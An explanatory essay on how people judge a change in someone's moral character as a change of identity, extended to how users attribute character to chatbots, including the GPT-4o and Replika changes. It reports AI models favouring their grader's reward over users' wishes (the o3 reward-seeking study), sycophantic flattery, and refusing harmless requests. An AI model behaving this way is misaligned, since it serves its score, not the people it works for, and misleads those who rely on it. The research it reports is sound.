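If an employee becomes short-tempered with everyone, at home as well as at work, after a year at the complaints desk, his friends may say he isn't the same person anymore. They probably wouldn't say so if he had forgotten his French or started wearing glasses. Psychologists and philosophers have tested which changes lead people to say this. They have found that a change in moral character matters more than almost any other change they have tested, but they disagree about what people mean when they say someone isn't the same person.

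### Losing a conscience and losing a memory

John Locke and many later philosophers thought that memory makes someone the same person over time. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) studied what ordinary people think. They had 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Different participants read different descriptions of the patient after surgery, then rated the statement that he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

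Readers' average rating was 2.3 when the patient thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognize objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires. It was 4.8 when he had lost his conscience and couldn't tell right from wrong or feel for people who were suffering. Since 4 was neutral, only the loss of conscience led readers on average to deny that he was Jim, and they didn't deny it very firmly.

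Two of the other experiments were about single traits. In one, 209 people rated how much a person would change after taking a pill that removed one trait and left everything else unchanged. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each change in him would affect his "true self."

| Kind of trait | Average change after the pill | Average change in the old friend |
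|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61% | 62% |
| Personality | 52% | 45% |
| Memory | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

"Personality" here means traits with little moral content, such as shyness. Rudeness and conscientiousness, one of the Big Five traits, counted as moral. A friend who had become rude scored 66%, compared with 49% for one whose childhood memories had faded.

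Some memories mattered much more than others. People judged that losing memories of commuting to work changed a person by 22%, while losing cherished memories of time with parents changed him by 53%. They put the change at 19% for a pill that left someone unable to recognize celebrities and 69% for one that left him unable to recognize his family. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that people care most about whatever affects relationships. Heiphetz (2018) similarly suggests that people see widely shared moral beliefs as especially central to identity because changing them would alter friendships.

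People do not seem to choose the traits that best distinguish individuals. In another of the experiments, 318 people imagined that a man's soul had moved into a new body, and rated which of his traits would move with it. Honesty averaged 5.4 out of 7 and fingerprints came last at 1.6, even though many people are honest and fingerprints are distinctive enough for police to identify people by them.

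In the remaining experiment, 118 people judged which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89% of its pairings, intelligence in 38% and messiness in 6%. But the instructions had told them that the person's "true self" would survive while more superficial traits might change. They may have been judging which traits are deep rather than what makes the reborn person the same individual.

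Feldman and Wong successfully replicated the 2014 research in 2025, according to FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a database of replications.

### When a relative falls ill

Brain transplants and migrating souls are a long way from ordinary life, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) turned to people who had watched someone change. They recruited 248 volunteers from online support groups, most of them patients' spouses or partners. The patients had one of three diseases:

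- Frontotemporal dementia (76 patients) often makes people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others.
- Alzheimer's disease (114 patients) typically damages memory.
- Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS (58 patients), mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison.

The volunteers rated how strongly they sensed that the patient was "still the same person underneath," from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Three other questions, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, gave the same order. Severity doesn't explain the differences, since the volunteers thought all three diseases interfered with daily life about equally.

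Strohminger and Nichols estimated how much each symptom contributed to perceived identity change when the others stayed the same. A one standard deviation increase in moral change went with a 0.73 standard deviation increase in perceived identity change, compared with 0.15 for trouble with language. Memory loss, depression and changes in nonmoral personality had no measurable effect.

The evidence that memory doesn't matter is weaker than it looks. This analysis measured memory loss with a single rating, which is more prone to random error than the fifteen ratings it used for moral change. When a separate analysis of the Alzheimer's patients used five memory ratings, the estimate for memory rose to 0.28, compared with a little over 0.5 for morality. With only 114 patients, chance could produce an estimate of 0.28, but it hardly suggests that memory has no effect.

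The same person rated both the patient's moral change and whether he still seemed himself. A wife who feels she has lost her husband may remember him as kinder than he was, and so exaggerate his decline. Strohminger and Nichols found that a model in which perceived identity change damaged the relationship fitted their data better than one in which the damage came first. But a survey taken at one time can't establish that order. Researchers would have to question couples before the illness and follow them through it.

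### Changes for the better and for the worse

Phineas Gage was a railroad worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his head in 1848. In a 2015 experiment, the philosopher Kevin Tobia gave people a fictional version of the story. Some read that a kind Phineas had become cruel, and others that a cruel Phineas had become kind. They then read about two men who disagreed. Art thought Phineas had changed but was still the same person, while Bart thought Phineas no longer existed and a different person had taken his place.

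In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art that Phineas is still the same person) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart that he isn't). Participants agreed with Bart more when Phineas had become cruel (an average of 3.3) than when he had improved (2.7), a difference of *d* = 0.39. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant leaned toward thinking that even the cruel man was still Phineas.

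De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, attribute the difference to a belief that everyone has a true self that is good, so people think a cruel man who becomes kind has moved closer to his true self and a kind man who becomes cruel has moved away from it. They cite research that found this belief even among misanthropes and in three cultures that emphasize people's dependence on one another. The belief may be part of a broader habit that extends to things other than people. Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, describes experiments in which people were more likely to say that a revised physics paper was no longer the same paper if the revision removed its good parts than if it removed its bad ones. The results were similar for a university, a nation and a rock band.

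The pill experiment fits this explanation less well. People thought losing psychopathy would change someone by 74% and losing empathy by 64%, although losing psychopathy is the improvement. The two changes may differ in size, whereas Tobia compared changes of the same size in opposite directions. Still, the result suggests that a large improvement can make someone seem more changed than a smaller decline.

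What counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. Strohminger and Nichols cite studies in which people's own moral beliefs influenced whether they attributed a moral change to someone's true self. Suppose a woman leaves the strict religion she grew up in. Her mother may say she has lost herself, while her college roommate may say she has finally become herself, even if they agree about everything she now believes and does.

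That threatens reliability more than ordinary error does, because averaging several people's opinions may not reduce it. If an employer asked ten members of the mother's congregation for references, their shared values would influence all ten answers in the same direction. Their close agreement would reveal more about the congregation than about the woman. Judges also differ in how much they care about morality. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give morality less extra weight, or none, when judging identity.

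The asymmetry would also be a strange rule for judging identity, because it would count someone as the same person after their character improved but as a different person after it worsened. A cruel man who became kind after one accident and cruel again after another would end up a different person from the one he was at the start, despite having the same body, memories and character.

### Changed or replaced

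In 2018 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected that this research had been about similarity, when it was supposed to be about numerical identity. Their example was Bob, who is generous and kind to animals at 20 but later robs stores and kicks dogs. People may well call him a different person. But as Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu explain the objection in *The moral self and moral duties* (2020), nobody would conclude that Bob needs a new passport or no longer owes his old debts.

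De Freitas and colleagues replied that similarity can't explain the difference between decline and improvement. Someone who goes from kind to cruel changes as much as someone who goes from cruel to kind, so if people were judging only similarity, the direction of the change shouldn't matter. They also thought that Gage's family and the relatives of dementia patients meant what they said. In their view, a passport is tied to a person's legal identity, which can continue after the person his family loved is gone.

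Starmans and Bloom accepted that people believe in a good true self, and that this belief makes improvement seem like less of a transformation, but they denied that it has anything to do with whether someone still exists. Even if kindness were the most important thing about Bob, he could lose it and still exist. They compared "no longer Gage" to "I'm just not myself today," which nobody means literally. They also argued that legal identity partly follows ordinary ideas about identity. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's dead body, the survivor would need a new name and papers, but nobody thinks someone needs them after becoming cruel.

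Starmans and Bloom have the stronger argument. Regular customers may say that a restaurant isn't the same place since the chef left, and the food may have been their only reason for going, but the same restaurant still owes last month's rent. The dispute is narrower than it sounds, though, because Starmans and Bloom agree that people may think severe dementia can end a person's existence while the body survives. They deny that people think the same about becoming immoral.

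Everett and colleagues looked for evidence in what people think they owe someone who has changed. If people believe that a loved one is literally gone, they should feel less duty toward the person who remains. In the first experiment, 290 participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. Both patients then fell ill, and there was only enough medicine for one.

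| | Neither patient is my loved one | I would save neither patient |
|---|---|---|
| No mental change | 18% | 7% |
| Both lost their memories | 32% | 5% |
| Both lost their consciences | 40% | 23% |

A participant could be sure that a patient without a conscience was her husband and still hesitate to save him, because these patients showed no reaction when the scientist threatened to torture people they used to care about. This is a simpler explanation for the answers than that losing a conscience seemed to end the person. The second experiment asked 288 people which patient they would take home and nurse. This time the loss of conscience had no reliable effect on judgments of identity, and Everett and colleagues couldn't explain why.

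A study of medical instructions avoids some of these problems. Brian Earp and colleagues described a woman who had signed a document refusing resuscitation and whose character later improved or declined through dementia. If people thought that moral decline had replaced her with someone else, they should have been less willing to apply her instructions after a decline than after an improvement. Knobe reports that the direction of the change made no difference.

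Everett and colleagues also question whether similarity and identity are fully separate. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is how strongly a person's mind is connected to a later mind through memories, intentions and traits. On this view, the connection comes in degrees, so a great change of character could weaken what matters in survival even if it didn't replace the person with someone else. But similarity alone wouldn't connect two minds in this way, even those of the cashier and her equally curt twin.

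### Asking how many people there are

Schwenkler and colleagues asked about numerical identity without using the phrase "same person." Participants read a story about Phineas, Art and Bart, and were then asked how many people it described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. Anyone who really thought that Phineas had ceased to exist should have answered two.

In the 268 answers analyzed, 92% of participants counted one person when Phineas became cruel, and 93% did when he became kind. Participants also strongly agreed that the man after the accident had once had the opposite character. Their counts did not depend on the direction of the change, although their answers about Art and Bart had.

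A second experiment, with 171 people in the final analysis, used the story of Jim's brain transplant again. Schwenkler and colleagues reworded it to avoid saying that the patient had "lost" anything, since that word implies that he existed before the surgery. Participants were again least willing to call the patient "still Jim" when he had no conscience, though the difference from having no memories could have been due to chance. Yet 93% of those who read about the patient without a conscience counted one person, compared with 86% of those who read that he was unchanged.

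In four studies with 2,446 people, Finlay and Starmans (2022) used simple examples about objects to teach the difference between being similar and being the same thing, then asked which kind of sameness a person had lost. People treated the changes from earlier research as losses of similarity. But when someone else's brain had replaced a person's entire brain, most said the person was no longer the same individual, although a substantial minority disagreed, perhaps because the body was still there. The majority's answer is some evidence that participants were not judging only by whether the body was the same.

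These questions are difficult in English because "same" can mean either the very same thing or the same kind of thing. Lithuanian uses *tas pats* for the first and *toks pats* for the second. Vilius Dranseika used this difference in a study with Nichols and Strohminger, whose earlier work had started the argument. According to INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, they found that when people call a morally altered person dramatically different, they mean that he has been transformed, and still regard him as numerically the same person.

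Knobe thinks "similarity" is also the wrong word for what people have in mind. He compares Phineas to a physics professor who runs experiments but ignores any evidence against her theory. She is a scientist in one sense, but in another she isn't truly one, because she lacks the values that science is supposed to be about. Likewise, a cruel Phineas may fail to live up to what people think Phineas was really about. This explains why the direction of a change matters without implying that anyone has disappeared.

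To test the idea, Knobe asked 205 people how much they agreed that the man was clearly still Phineas in one sense but ultimately not truly Phineas. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 5.5 when he had become cruel and 4.6 when he had become kind. The statement combines two claims, so a single rating can't show how strongly people believed each one. Still, most people were willing to say this about the cruel Phineas, whereas on average they hadn't sided with Bart.

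### How well friends know one another's morals

If people who say "he's not the same person" usually mean that his moral character has changed, their claim can't be more reliable than their judgments of moral character. *Agreement on the perception of moral character* (Helzer, Furr and colleagues, 2014) compared 173 people's ratings of their own morals with ratings by 493 of their friends, relatives and other acquaintances. Self-ratings correlated .36 with an acquaintance's rating, and two acquaintances' ratings of the same person correlated .24. Agreement was lower than researchers usually find for the Big Five personality traits.

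Agreement differed greatly between the groups included in the average. Two acquaintances' ratings of the same person correlated .36 for people from the local community but only .08 for students. Controlling for how much the acquaintances liked the person barely changed the results, so their agreement didn't come only from shared fondness. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* also found moderate agreement between people who knew each other well, although they tended to assume that the other person's morals were like their own.

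Agreement was highest for temperance, which includes not overindulging, at .42 between self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings and .35 between two acquaintances. For compassion, agreement between self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings was only .15, and for honesty, agreement between two acquaintances was .09. Helzer and colleagues found less agreement on items that were harder to observe or more flattering. This is a problem for judgments of identity, because people seem to attach the most importance to some of the traits they agree about least. Honesty and compassion were among the traits that people thought most likely to survive reincarnation.

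Judging a change is harder still. Suppose two friends' ratings of moral character correlate .24, and people's actual moral character correlates .75 over ten years. One friend rates each person at the start and a different friend does so at the end, with unrelated errors. If each set of ratings has a variance of 1, the variance that comes from real change is

2 × .24 × (1 − .75) = .12

The errors in the two ratings add another 2 × .76 = 1.52 to the variation in apparent change, so only about 7% of it is real. If ten friends rate each person each time, the figure rises to about 44%. One friend who judges on both occasions may do better than two different friends, because any lasting quirks in that friend's ratings cancel out. Changes as drastic as those in frontotemporal dementia are much easier to detect. But when someone says an old friend has become less honest, the most likely explanation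 may be that one of the two impressions was wrong.

### What people's answers can settle

These studies are good evidence about how people use the phrase "same person," but they can't establish what makes someone the same individual. Strohminger and Nichols describe their aim as explaining ordinary beliefs, and Everett and colleagues say that people may be mistaken about the nature of identity. Participants in the soul experiment gave similar answers whether or not they believed in souls, but this isn't evidence that souls exist.

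Ordinary judgments may still matter to philosophers, who often test theories of identity against what seems true in particular cases. A philosopher who claimed that people cease to exist when they lose their conscience would have to explain why more than nine in ten people disagree when asked to count the people in the story. But that result is compatible with both the view that identity depends on the body and the view that it depends on memory, because Phineas keeps his body and nothing in the story suggests that he has forgotten his past.

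## How people attribute character to chatbots, and how accurately

People now say "it's not the same anymore" about chatbots, too. Often a company has just replaced the model that runs the chatbot, so something has changed, but users are usually talking about its manner. They say the old chatbot was warm and the new one is cold. They base such judgments on what they have seen the chatbot write, much as a customer judges a cashier by what the cashier says and does. But a chatbot's behavior has quite different causes from a cashier's, and users can see very few of them.

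### Four causes of a reply

A typical chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Software picks a word at random, giving likelier words a better chance, then adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

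*P*(reply) = *P*(first word | *W*, *S*, *C*) × *P*(second word | *W*, *S*, *C*, first word) × …

*W* stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers its developer sets in training, first by having the model predict huge amounts of human writing and then by rewarding replies that graders score highly. *S* is the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the chatbot, which users usually can't see. *C* is the conversation so far, including the user's messages and, in many services, notes saved from earlier chats. The fourth cause is the random choice of words, so the same question can get a different reply a minute later.

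Suppose a supermarket's chatbot answers a question about bread with "What a wonderful question!" It may have done so because graders rewarded praise during training, because the supermarket asked for enthusiasm, because the customer was gushing, or because the software happened to pick an unlikely opening. Training is the closest of these to character, and the others look more like situation and luck. But if the supermarket never changes its instructions, enthusiasm is a lasting tendency of its chatbot, even if the same model is curt on a bank's website. Someone who calls it enthusiastic could be right if they mean the chatbot but wrong if they mean the model.

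A customer who can't see the hidden prompt is like someone who reads a pro-Castro essay without knowing that a teacher assigned the side. Jillian Fisher and colleagues deliberately put people in this position in an experiment that PsyPost describes. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans each chat with one of three versions of a language model, and used hidden instructions to give one version a liberal bias and another a conservative bias. A participant who concluded that the model itself was conservative would have been mistaken because they didn't know about the situation, which is the first reason Gilbert and Malone list for such mistakes.

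A user who hasn't seen a chatbot's prompt can still allow for what it might contain. Suppose half of all models tend to flatter, 30% of operators ask for flattery, and any model flatters 95% of the time when its operator asks. Without that request, models with the tendency flatter 60% of the time and the others 10%. A user who gets a flattering reply and assumes there are no instructions should be 86% sure that the model tends to flatter. A user who knows how often operators ask for flattery should be only 67% sure. If the user learns that this operator did ask, the reply is no evidence of the tendency, and the user should be 50% sure, as before the reply.

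### A robot with an assigned speech

Even people who know about the instructions may not allow for them. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, adapted the assigned-essay design for machines. The 231 Americans in their analysis watched a one-minute speech for or against legalizing medical marijuana. The speaker was either a research assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and both used the same scripts. Participants were told either that the speaker had chosen the side or that someone had assigned it. They then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalization) to 7 (supports it).

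| Speaker | Speech for legalization | Speech against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who chose the side | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Person with an assigned side | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot that "chose" the side | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot with an assigned side | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

When the side was assigned, the gap for the robot was more than twice the gap for the person. Nearly all of the difference came from the unpopular speech, against legalization, which participants took as a much stronger sign of the robot's opinion than of the person's. They were also more confident that they knew what the robot believed.

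Whether this is a mistake depends on what participants meant. Edwards and Edwards doubt that "error" is the right word, because a programmed robot, unlike a person, has no private opinion for its speech to misrepresent. Participants may also have thought that a robot's "choice" was just another kind of programming, in which case it made sense to ignore whether the robot had chosen its side. They did, however, have a better impression of the robot that opposed legalization when someone had assigned it that side (4.71 out of 7) than when it had supposedly chosen it (3.91). They showed no such leniency toward the person.

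Aike Horstmann and Nicole Krämer's *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) had a similarly mixed result. Participants read about Pepper, a robot, giving someone positive or negative feedback during a quiz. They held the robot less responsible for the feedback when the description said that programmers had written it in advance than when it said the robot had generated it. But their ratings of the robot's sociability depended directly only on whether the feedback was positive or negative. They seem to have ignored the programming when judging the robot's manner.

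People judge robots somewhat differently from how they judge one another. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 Swedish students pictures of a person or a robot doing things such as mopping a floor, burning a cake or lying about having cooked dinner. The students rated the plausibility of various explanations, using Böhm and Pfister's categories. Their ratings for the person and the robot were very similar, and they agreed with one another almost as much about the robot as about the person. But they found goals and dispositions more plausible as explanations of the person's behavior than of the robot's. So people may infer an attitude more strongly from a robot's speech than from a person's, yet be less willing to explain a robot's actions by its character.

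Research on current AI systems has dealt more with blame than with attitudes. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people read about an AI system that made money by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and its blame at 74 when the user had asked only for money, but at 62 and 47 when the user had ordered the hacking. Participants therefore discounted for the user's instructions, which were explicit in the story. They were less willing to discount for the AI's training. When the story also mentioned the developer, participants rated the developer as an important cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI.

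Chatbots would make a better test of correspondence bias than the Castro essays did, because a researcher can find out what the "writer" would have done without the instructions. She could show people replies from a model with instructions to flatter, tell half of the people about the instructions, and ask how often the model would flatter otherwise. She could then remove the instructions and compare those estimates with how often the model flatters.

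### What users bring to the conversation

Users' expectations also affect the character they find in a chatbot. Researchers at MIT told each of 310 participants that an AI agent had no motives, cared about their well-being, or meant to deceive them. MIT News reports that half of each group then talked to a program based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler chatbot that follows fixed rules. According to Scientific American, people who expected a caring AI had a more positive experience than those who expected bad intentions, though both groups used the same programs.

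Some of this may have been in the conversation itself. Someone who expects kindness may write more kindly, and because a language model bases its replies partly on the user's messages, its replies may well become kinder too. In Mark Snyder's telephone experiment, men brought out warmth in the women they believed to be attractive, and a chatbot should be at least as easy to influence. A suspicious user and a trusting one can therefore describe the same chatbot differently and both be accurate about how it behaved with them.

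Operators can also create expectations. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that describing language models as companions affected which mental capacities people attributed to them. Participants who thought the models had more developed cognitive abilities also relied more on their answers. Even the label "AI" may make a difference. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), people held a car's warning system partly responsible for what happened if it was powered by AI, but not if it was purely mechanical.

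*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how much of a mind people attribute to a chatbot may depend more on the user than on the chatbot's manner. Nine of the 13 user characteristics tested, including attachment anxiety, increased this attribution, while the chatbot's social style had little effect. But language models simulated the users, and the results varied with the model used. Yan and colleagues offer the findings as hypotheses to test in studies of people.

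### Whether people agree about a chatbot's personality

People can recognize a personality that a designer has deliberately given a chatbot. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Elayne Ruane and colleagues in which users correctly identified extraversion and agreeableness from a chatbot's language alone. Differences between models are harder to judge when nobody has exaggerated them.

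In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this with models from 17 developers. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and had every model answer each item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them on the same traits. Three AI models rated all 2,500, though none rated replies from its own developer's models.

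| Trait | Reliability of a model's average rating by people | Correlation between people and AI judges | Correlation between people and the model's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | .47 | .59 | .18 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | .31 | .25 | −.10 |
| Guardedness (refuses, is cautious) | .62 | .63 | −.14 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | .50 | .55 | .10 |
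| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles) | .31 | .53 | .40 |

People who rated the same reply agreed moderately, with correlations between .18 and .43 depending on the trait. Raters agreed much less about the models themselves. Each model's average had a reliability of only .31 to .62, even though it came from about 37 ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the ratings of two people who each judged every model by a single reply, usually to different requests, would correlate at only .01 to .04. Reaching a reliability of .80 would take roughly 90 ratings per model for guardedness and more than 300 for deference or verbosity.

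These figures are low partly because the requests varied so much. A model has little chance to be guarded when someone asks for a recipe. The raters were also strangers reading isolated replies, whereas a regular user may have read thousands. The models may also differ less from one another than people do. Still, the figures are much lower than the correlations between two friends' ratings of the same person, which typically fall between .34 and .46. Judging a new model's character from its first answer is less reliable than judging the curt cashier's from one exchange.

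The average ratings did contain real information. People's ratings correlated .51 on average with those of the AI judges, which had seen more than eight times as many replies. Models that people considered verbose tended to write longer replies (.44) and more disclaimers (.41). But the people and the judges rated replies to the same 20 requests, so these correlations are weak evidence that users' impressions would predict how a model handles new requests. To test that, researchers would have to collect users' ratings first and then observe the model on different tasks.

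### A model's description of itself

Another way to assess a chatbot's character is to ask it. Zou and colleagues tried this in *Can LLM "Self-Report"?* (2025). They created 500 chatbots with different personality designs, gave them standard personality questionnaires, and had people talk to them. The questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with the personalities people perceived.

That might have happened because questionnaires designed for humans cover the wrong things, so Contreras wrote his own, but his results were no better. The average correlation between a model's answers and people's ratings of it was .09, and only the correlation for verbosity was sizable. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it nearly two standard deviations below average on guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it a little below average, but people rated it almost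 two standard deviations above. Unreliable ratings can't explain this, because guardedness was the trait people rated most reliably.

Personality questionnaires are misleading because chatbots answer them so consistently. In *Vibe Check* (2025), four leading models each completed a short Big Five questionnaire 30 times and produced much the same profile every time. In a person, that consistency would suggest a clear self-image, but *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that answers can be systematic without reflecting a trait, for example if a model tends to choose a certain kind of response whatever the question. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) adds that models give socially desirable answers because it is obvious what the items measure.

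*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in tests of risk-taking, bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a test were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, when chance alone would give 50%. Some larger models did better, including Qwen3 235B, for which 82% of the links went in the expected direction.

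They also instructed models to be agreeable, which sharply raised the models' agreeableness scores but had little effect on how often they gave in to a user. An operator's instructions might therefore make a chatbot sound accommodating without making it any more likely to give way, which matters to anyone judging it by its tone. Instructions clearly can change more than tone, however, as they did in Fisher's liberal and conservative versions.

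Under some conditions, narrower questions predict a chatbot's behavior better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they would turn over cards in a gambling game. When the models were tested later in the same conversation, their answers correlated .40 with their behavior on three of four tasks, not far below the .47 typical of people. Their Big Five scores barely predicted their behavior.

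However, the model's earlier answers were still in the text it was responding to and may have influenced its later behavior. When the researchers put the questions and the test in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for behavior that depended less on the immediate prompt, such as implicit bias. A chatbot's answer about whether it flatters people is therefore probably a better guide to its next few replies than to its replies in later conversations.

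Observers' ratings of a model's personality seem to be more reliable than the model's ratings of itself. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) had AI models talk to a second model and rate its personality, then compared those ratings with people's. On every Big Five trait, the observers' ratings were closer to people's than the self-ratings were. The comparison used ratings from only 16 people, but the result fits what Vazire found for traits that people are tempted to flatter themselves about.

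### Pleasing the grader

People can describe a model's behavior accurately and still be wrong about why it behaves that way. Developers usually reward a model during training for replies that satisfy users, so a model that has learned to serve users may behave identically to one that has learned to get high scores from whatever person or program grades its work. An observer could tell the two apart only when the reply that would score highest differs from the one that would serve the user best.

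Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI created such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, then tested which behavior it favored. Versions from later in training favored the rewarded behavior more.

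Suppose two such versions each help a customer write a good, polite complaint, and he calls both considerate. For the purpose of writing complaints, he's right. But if the grader rewards long letters and the customer needs a short one, the versions may differ. Like the flatterer's boss, who sees only the warmth, he couldn't have known this from the earlier letters.

People's motives are hard to see too, but observers know from long experience what people generally want. It's much less clear what to assume about a system whose developer has rewarded it for seeming helpful. The o3 versions also lacked safety training, so their results don't establish how strongly a finished chatbot favors its grader.

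### One model, many users

In some ways, a chatbot should be easier to judge than a person. Millions of people may talk to one model, and the errors in their separate impressions can average out, as they do across repeated observations. An experimenter can also put the model in exactly the same situation again, which is impossible with a person because they remember the first time.

A user could answer all three of Kelley's questions in an afternoon. If a chatbot praises his poem, he can give the poem to other chatbots (consensus), have a friend submit it from her own account (distinctiveness), and submit it again in a fresh conversation (consistency). He can also submit a deliberately bad poem. If the chatbot praises that too, he has evidence that it praises poems regardless of quality, which he could not have gotten from its praise for his own poem.

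Averaging across users doesn't remove causes they all share, though. Everyone who uses the supermarket's chatbot gets the same system prompt, so a thousand customers who call it enthusiastic are still describing the model and its instructions together. The customer who watched 25 sales on the Saturday before Christmas had the same problem. To separate the model's character from the effect of its instructions, someone has to see the same model with other instructions.

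Personalization causes the opposite problem, because it gives users different chatbots to judge. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) let people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders, and services that save notes about a user can have a similar effect. One user's chatbot may then be blunt and another's soothing. Each user's judgment can be accurate in Swann's circumscribed sense, about how the chatbot behaves with her, but one user's review calling it blunt won't help the other much.

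Users may also not notice that the model they are judging has changed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives two examples from GPT-4o, long the standard model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model and then withdrew the update because the replies were too flattering. A user who called GPT-4o sensible in March and another who called it a sycophant in April may both have been right, even though its name had not changed. In late September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked, so a user who found GPT-4o oddly formal whenever he was upset might have been describing a different model.

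Averaging across a chatbot's replies does not give a reliable picture of its character unless someone records which model and which instructions produced each reply. Users may not be able to tell when either has changed, whereas a customer can at least see that a cashier is the same person as yesterday, even if the cashier changes over the years.

### Replika and GPT-4o

Users can react strongly when a company openly changes a chatbot. Many users of Replika, an AI companion app, treated their companion as a romantic partner. In February 2023 the company removed erotic role-play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) that many users felt their companion was no longer the same one. Those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn it and to value the "new" companion less.

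*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes another study of the Replika change, in which users compared the change to their companion's death. Lai also recounts research by Jaime Banks on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some of its users tried to "reincarnate" their companion by recreating its persona on a different service. Others believed it was irrevocably dead and grieved for it. These users had lost the same product, so their reactions depended partly on whether they thought the companion's character could exist apart from the app.

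Replika's users noticed a real change in February 2023, when their companions began turning away affection. The companions were following a new company rule, so a user who felt that his had grown cold toward him was attributing to character what the situation explained. The company soon restored the old behavior for people who had joined before the change. This makes the situational explanation more plausible, since the old behavior could return without any change in the companion's "feelings".

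With GPT-4o, the company replaced the model itself. Wu gives the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default in ChatGPT and OpenAI removes GPT-4o, then restores it after protests |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

Lai analyzed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% said the user depended on it for work or other practical purposes. Lai also cites press coverage of a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Some complaints were plainly about character. One user dismissed GPT-5's greater intelligence, saying that many smart people are unpleasant.

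Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had a language model sort them. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of anything equivalent. Users' rights came up in 29%, an argument that doesn't require any view about the model's character. The posts in Wu's sample came from only 6,270 accounts, and those in Lai's from 381, so they show the views of committed protesters rather than those of the typical user.

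The protesters were right that GPT-5 was a different model, but it is less clear that it was colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examined the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were "cold" and "soulless" and, as its title indicates, disputes that they were less empathetic. The paper assessed psychological safety, so it may have counted as empathy something other than what users missed. A doctor can respond correctly to a patient's distress and still seem distant. Users were also comparing a model they had talked to for a year with one they had just started using, and they had learned how to get the replies they liked from the old one. Some of the warmth they missed may have come from the conversation rather than from either model.

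Blind comparisons would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could show former GPT-4o users unlabeled replies from both models to the same messages and ask which came from GPT-4o. If the users could tell reliably, that would show they knew the model's manner, but not that they were right to call it kind.

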